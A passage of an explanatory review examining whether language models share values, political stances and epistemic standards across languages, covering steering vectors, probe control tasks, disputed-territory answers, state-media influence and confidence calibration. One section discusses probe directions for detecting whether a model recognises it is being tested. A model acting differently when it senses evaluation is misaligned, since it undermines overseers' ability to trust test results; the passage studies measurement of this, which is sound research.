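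The study also found that the prompted vectors share a component that has little to do with any particular value. When the researchers subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values, the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. This shared component also made the model follow some instructions unrelated to values more closely, such as using the right gender in a translation. Han and colleagues conclude that it mainly encodes compliance with instructions. When a value vector carries over between languages, part of its effect could therefore come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

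### One correction for different political leanings

In *BACH-V* and the study of Schwartz's values, the researchers did not check whether the model's stance differed between languages before steering. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) measured political stances before trying to correct them. They gave models the Political Compass questionnaire in 33 languages, using human translations, and scored the answers from −10 to 10. The average was −1.5 in Arabic, −1.0 in Afrikaans and +1.2 in Amharic, and none of the three confidence intervals included zero. The score is based on how strongly the model agrees with each statement, so a greater tendency to agree in Amharic could account for part of the gap.

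The researchers then steered Mistral 7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model towards neutral answers. They first rotated the hidden states of each language to match the English ones. They then applied the same correction in every language, making it stronger when the model's next-word prediction was more certain. Afterwards, answers in most languages were close to neutral, and the differences between languages were smaller. Separate corrections for each language had worked less evenly.

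If the models' stances really differed, this comes close to the case in the invented example, where several languages share one direction but have different positions along it. But some of the similarity between languages came from the rotation. A direction from English that worked in Amharic without rotation would have been stronger evidence of a shared representation. Nadeem and colleagues also warn that using English as the reference may leave an English slant in the result. A model that scores close to zero in every language would then place the political centre consistently across languages, but that centre could still be an English one.

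### What a probe can learn on its own

All these studies assume that a probe or vector has found something in the model. A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of an older language model called ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those. Nothing in the language connects a word with its random label, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

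selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Type of probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| More flexible, with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate, but the flexible one had low selectivity, meaning it could learn random labels almost as well as real ones. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has relied on irrelevant features. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the linear probe was more selective on the second.

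Even a highly selective probe can detect information that the model does not use. A model given a newspaper column in favour of an inheritance tax probably encodes the columnist's stance, because this helps it predict the next sentence. A probe could detect that stance perfectly even if the stance had no influence on the model's own answer about the tax. A value probe trained on other people's arguments may therefore find the text's stance instead of the model's.

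Researchers sometimes test whether a model uses a property by removing the property's direction from the hidden states and checking whether the answers change. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that unchanged answers after removing a single direction do not establish that the model did not need the property. The model may hold the same information along other directions, where a newly trained probe could still find it.

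### The wording behind a direction

A direction can also depend on how researchers wrote their prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined a method for detecting whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. The method takes the average hidden state for prompts whose introductions announce a test and subtracts the average for prompts whose introductions look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of introduction, which gives 36 pairs, and put them around the same tasks.

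In ten open models, directions from the same pair of introductions were almost identical across tasks, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. The choice of introductions also affected the conclusions about model size. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the introductions used.

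Noël adapted the idea of a control task to directions of this kind. For each pair of prompts, a random sign decides which hidden state to subtract from the other:

d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i), with each s_i randomly +1 or −1

Here a_i and b_i are the hidden states for the two prompts in pair i. The random signs remove any consistent meaning from the direction, yet it still reached between 70% and 116% of the scores that an earlier study published for four models. This is partly because the method reports the best score from any layer, so the direction has many chances to score well by luck.

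Noël studied test recognition and refusals, so the effect could be larger or smaller for values. If it is similar, comparisons between languages could understate or overstate what the languages share. A similarity of 0.4 between the English and Korean directions for fairness would look low, but two English directions based on different prompts might be no more similar. A direction might also work in several languages because the translations all preserve the same style of prompt. In C-Voices, one model wrote all the dilemmas from a common set of instructions. Using several independent sets of prompts in each language would show how much of the similarity depends on the prompts.

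Steering experiments also need a control, because adding any vector to the hidden states can disturb a model and change its ratings. The C-Voices study compared its vectors with three other steering methods, but all three used the same dilemmas to find values. A random vector of the same length would have shown how much the ratings rise when the vector has nothing to do with values.

### An experiment that separates topic from stance

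The nearest existing design is in *Clash of Languages*, which compared passages for and against a position within the same topic. Passages in favour scored higher on average than passages against in 94.9% of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic. Individual passages were harder to separate, with the probe correctly ranking a pair from opposite sides about 79% of the time. Both sides wrote about the same topic, so the topic alone could not produce this result. But because each probe read embeddings in a single language, the study cannot show whether a model encodes stances the same way in two languages, or whether it uses that encoding when it answers.

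An experiment on an open model could test both:

1. Write English passages for and against an inheritance tax, in several styles. Match the two sides for length, tone and the number of negations, so that a probe cannot rely on them.
2. Subtract the average hidden state for the passages against the tax from the average for those in favour. The topic largely cancels out, which leaves a direction for the stance.
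3. Ask Hindi speakers to write their own passages, and test whether the English direction tells the two sides apart. Directions from shuffled labels show how well it would do by chance.
4. Add the direction while the model answers open questions about the tax in Hindi, and then subtract it. The answers should move towards the tax in one case and against it in the other, while answers on unrelated subjects stay the same. Random directions should have neither effect.
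5. Ask the same questions in both languages without steering. Record which side the answers take, and where the hidden states lie along the direction just before the model answers.

The third and fourth steps test whether the two languages share an encoding of the stance, and only the fifth shows which side the model's answers take without steering. If the English direction could steer Hindi answers both ways, but the unsteered English and Hindi answers took opposite sides, the model would have a shared representation and different stances. If the direction had no effect in Hindi, that would be weaker evidence of separate representations, since the direction may be a poor estimate.

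The positions in the fifth step need a common zero across languages, for the same reason that questionnaires need equal intercepts. Suppose writing a text in Hindi adds 0.5 to its stance coordinate, whatever its content. A neutral answer in Hindi would then look like mild support for the tax. Researchers could correct for this by measuring where each answer falls between the average positions of passages for and against the tax in the same language.

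Researchers would also have to check that the direction represents the model's own stance. They could calculate a second direction from the model's unprompted answers for and against the tax and see whether it matches the first. They could also test the measure on a model trained to take opposite sides in the two languages. If the measure found the same position in both, it would probably be detecting the topic rather than the model's stance.

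Evidence from one topic is not enough to identify a value. A model might support inheritance tax because it favours equality, or because it has learned that economists often defend the tax. If equality is the reason, a direction learned from arguments about inheritance tax should also predict and change the model's answers about school fees or access to hospitals, in both Hindi and English.

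## Do consistent answers show common epistemic assumptions?

A model can reach the same conclusion in two languages while relying on different evidence. Besides factual claims and value judgments, an answer rests on epistemic assumptions about evidence, authority and confidence. Here are two invented answers to a patient who asks whether to try acupuncture for chronic back pain:

| | Answer in English | Answer in German |
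|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | Acupuncture relieves some patients' pain | The same |
| Value judgment | Relief is worth the cost of a few sessions | The same |
| Epistemic assumption | Clinical trials settle whether it works | Doctors' experience settles whether it works |

Both answers recommend acupuncture, so a consistency score would count them as a match. The difference would show only if the evidence changed. If a large, careful trial found no benefit, the English answer should change, but the German one could stay the same.

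Answers can also differ when the model applies the same rule everywhere. For example, a model that always follows the patient's national guidelines will give different advice where those guidelines differ.

### Medical advice

Researchers disagree about whether such differences are errors. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments on both sides.

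One side holds that medical correctness does not depend on language. A drug works by the same mechanism whether someone asks about it in Hindi or English, and a Hindi speaker who gets a worse answer may be harmed. Most multilingual medical tests rely on this view. Their developers translate the questions and correct answers from one language and count any other answer as a mistake. Two tests based on a Spanish licensing exam, for example, kept the Spanish doctors' answers in every other language without input from doctors elsewhere. Bui and colleagues object that this work has "assumed rather than proven" that answers should be the same across languages.

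Others argue that sound advice depends on local guidelines, treatments and services. American guidelines for estimating the risk of fractures from osteoporosis combine bone density with a tool that uses about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use a tool with more than 50. A test can also penalise good local advice. In one study that Bui and colleagues cite, a chatbot for women in India lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

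Local medicine does not explain every difference, though. Another study in the review found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression in Chinese compared with English.

Bui and colleagues also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two positions. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States chose consistency, and only the German result differed significantly from an even split. About 19% of anthropologists chose it. Respondents could write in another answer, but the researchers assigned these answers to one of the two positions or left them out. The percentages therefore do not show how many doctors wanted the same facts about drugs everywhere but local advice on screening. No one has tested which approach leads to better outcomes for patients.

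The two positions conflict less if the prompt includes the patient's country, because the language of a question doesn't reliably show where the patient lives. A patient in Berlin needs advice that fits the German health system whether she writes in German, Turkish or English. Researchers could therefore state the patient's country in every prompt and vary only the language. If the advice still changed, local guidelines could not be the reason.

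### Disputed territories

Answers about who owns a territory often change with the language of the question. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built a dataset called BorderLines, which covers 251 disputed territories. They asked models questions such as "Is Ceuta a territory of Spain or Morocco?" in English and in the main language of each country with a claim, 49 languages in all. For territories that a single country controls, they calculated

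Δ = (C − N) / N

GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages, a relative difference of about 22%.

GPT-4 answered that Crimea belongs to Russia when asked in Russian, and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. In Russian, it also noted that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, and in Ukrainian, that the annexation was illegal. The answers therefore seem to differ less about what happened than about whether control or international recognition determines which country Crimea belongs to. They may also reflect two readings of the phrase "a territory of".

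GPT-4 gave consistent answers about the Golan Heights in Hebrew and Arabic, naming Israel, which controls the area, and noting that Syria's claim has international recognition. But this agreement does not show that the model applied a common rule. If it had always gone by control, it would have named Russia in Ukrainian too, and if it had always gone by recognition, it would have named Syria for the Golan Heights.

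Giving the model an explicit rule did not make its answers consistent in this case. When the researchers told GPT-4 to reason from the territory's main religion and language, the Hebrew answer described the Golan Heights as Jewish and Hebrew-speaking and assigned it to Israel. The Arabic answer described it as Muslim and Arabic-speaking and assigned it to Syria. The population is split roughly evenly between Israelis and Arabs, most of whom are Druze. Both answers used the same kind of argument but based it on different factual claims.

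GPT-4 is now an old model, and the questions were machine-translated. A follow-up, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), tested four other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and had them consult articles from state media before answering. In one setup, the models used only Russian outlets for questions in Russian and only Ukrainian outlets for questions in Ukrainian. In the other, they drew on the outlets of all the countries with a claim for every question.

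All four models were more consistent across languages with the common pool than with separate sources. But their English answers also agreed least with Wikipedia, the study's reference, when they used the common pool. Access to the same sources can therefore make answers more alike without making them more accurate.

The experiment also suggests how a common epistemic assumption could produce different answers. A model that treats whatever text it was just given as reliable will give pro-Russian answers after articles from Russian outlets and pro-Ukrainian answers after articles from Ukrainian ones. The answers differed most when the articles were ones that a government's outlets had published in English. Either those articles were more one-sided, or English text influenced the models more.

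### State media in the training text

Models also learn from state media during pretraining, which in some languages supply a large share of the available text. Li and colleagues found that state media accounted for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in a large web collection, but only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced the effect of Chinese state media on models' answers about China. They first searched a public collection of training text for passages that closely matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from these articles, which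 suggests that their developers had trained them on similar text.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B on three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and ordinary web pages. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China's socialist system a form of democracy.

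The effect spread most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese used in the articles. Chinese and Japanese answers that come to agree in this way don't independently confirm each other, just as copies of one newspaper don't in Wittgenstein's example.

Commercial models showed a similar difference between languages. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but showed no preference on questions unrelated to China. Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.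 The researchers have since replicated the main comparisons with newer models.

The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text commercial models were trained on. The extra training is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show what Llama learned. Llama may have come to treat the government as a reliable source, which would be a change in its epistemic assumptions, or it may only have learned particular claims about China.

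Citations show more directly which sources a system relies on. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that 16.7% of AI systems' news citations went to state-controlled media when the question was in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% when it was in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the gap. But a system may cite more Russian state media in Russian because its search returns more of it, not because it treats those outlets as more reliable.

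### Words that express confidence

Researchers can compare expressed confidence by counting phrases such as "probably" and "I think", but this misses positions that a model takes without such phrases. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) put 104 questions and claims to eight models, on subjects from public policy to chemistry and art. Two other language models sorted the sentences of each answer into reports of facts or other people's views, statements of the answering model's own stance, and filler.

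When the prompt asked for the model's "take", most models used almost no first-person phrases such as "in my view", but roughly 27% to 48% of their non-filler sentences expressed a stance. Counting those phrases would have missed these opinions. The test was only in English, and no human checked the labels.

Comparing languages is also difficult because their speakers use and interpret expressions of certainty differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o the same exam questions in five languages and told it to say how sure it was. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak, such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English.

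This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o was less sure in Japanese, since Japanese speakers often soften their statements out of habit. Bilingual people in the same study were more likely to rely on uncertain answers in Japanese than in English, so they seem to have treated some Japanese hedges as a matter of style. But GPT-4o's strong expressions in Mandarin could mislead users. When it sounded certain, it was wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English.

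*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) reports that native speakers of different languages also read such phrases differently. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain phrases higher than speakers of the other five languages did, while Japanese speakers rated the most certain phrases lower. A model that used equally strong words in every language could therefore leave readers with different impressions of how sure it was.

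### Is the confidence justified?

A model's confidence can instead be compared with how often it is right. If it is 80% confident in a set of answers, about 80% of them should be correct. Terranova and colleagues measured departures from this ideal with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

They sorted answers into groups by confidence. For each group b, n_b is the number of answers, acc_b is the share that are correct, and conf_b is the average confidence. N is the total number of answers.

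A model could be 90% confident in every answer but right 85% of the time in English and 60% in Hindi. It would then be overconfident by 5 percentage points in English and 30 in Hindi. Its confidence would be consistent across the two languages, but a model that applied a common standard well would be less confident in Hindi.

Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models in seven languages. English had the lowest calibration error on average, but its lead over French was not statistically significant. Differences between languages remained after they controlled for accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a related gap in a Llama 3 model. In English, the model's confidence was 23.8 percentage points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. In other languages, the difference averaged 6.3 points, so its confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right.

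Some of the information behind this confidence may still be common to several languages. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on a model's hidden states in French to predict whether its answers were correct, then applied it to other languages without further training. On one set of questions, the probe scored a correct answer from Qwen3 8B higher than an incorrect one 82% of the time in both French and Spanish, 73% in Polish and 70% in English, compared with 50% for guessing.

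This is the closest evidence here of a shared internal basis for confidence, but it does not establish a common standard of evidence. The probe could predict correctness fairly well even before the model answered, so it may partly be detecting which questions are easy. Kyriakou and colleagues did not test whether this information affects how sure the model sounds.

### A common standard or a memorised claim?

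If a model gives the same answer in 20 languages, that antibiotics do not cure colds, it may be weighing the evidence the same way each time, or it may be repeating a claim that appears throughout its training text. Agreement on familiar claims is consistent with both explanations. Even the same mistake across languages can be good evidence of a common store of facts without showing why the model accepts the claim.

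There is little direct evidence of common epistemic assumptions. The studies of territories and state media changed which claims a model had read, but did not test how it weighs conflicting sources in each language. Most of the work on confidence used fairly small models and questions with known answers. Anthropic found that Claude leaned furthest toward rigour in English and Russian, which suggests that demands for evidence may vary by language, but the conversations it studied also differed across languages.

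A better test would use a made-up drug, so that the model has no claims about it to remember. In every language, the model would read that a trial with 5,000 patients found the drug effective, and that the health ministry of a named country says it does not work. The researchers would then reduce the trial to 20 patients, or replace the ministry with a newspaper. If the model applies a common standard, its conclusion and confidence should change in much the same way in each language. If its English answers followed the trial and its Hindi answers followed the ministry, the model would be relying on different authorities in the two languages, even if its answers about familiar drugs agreed.
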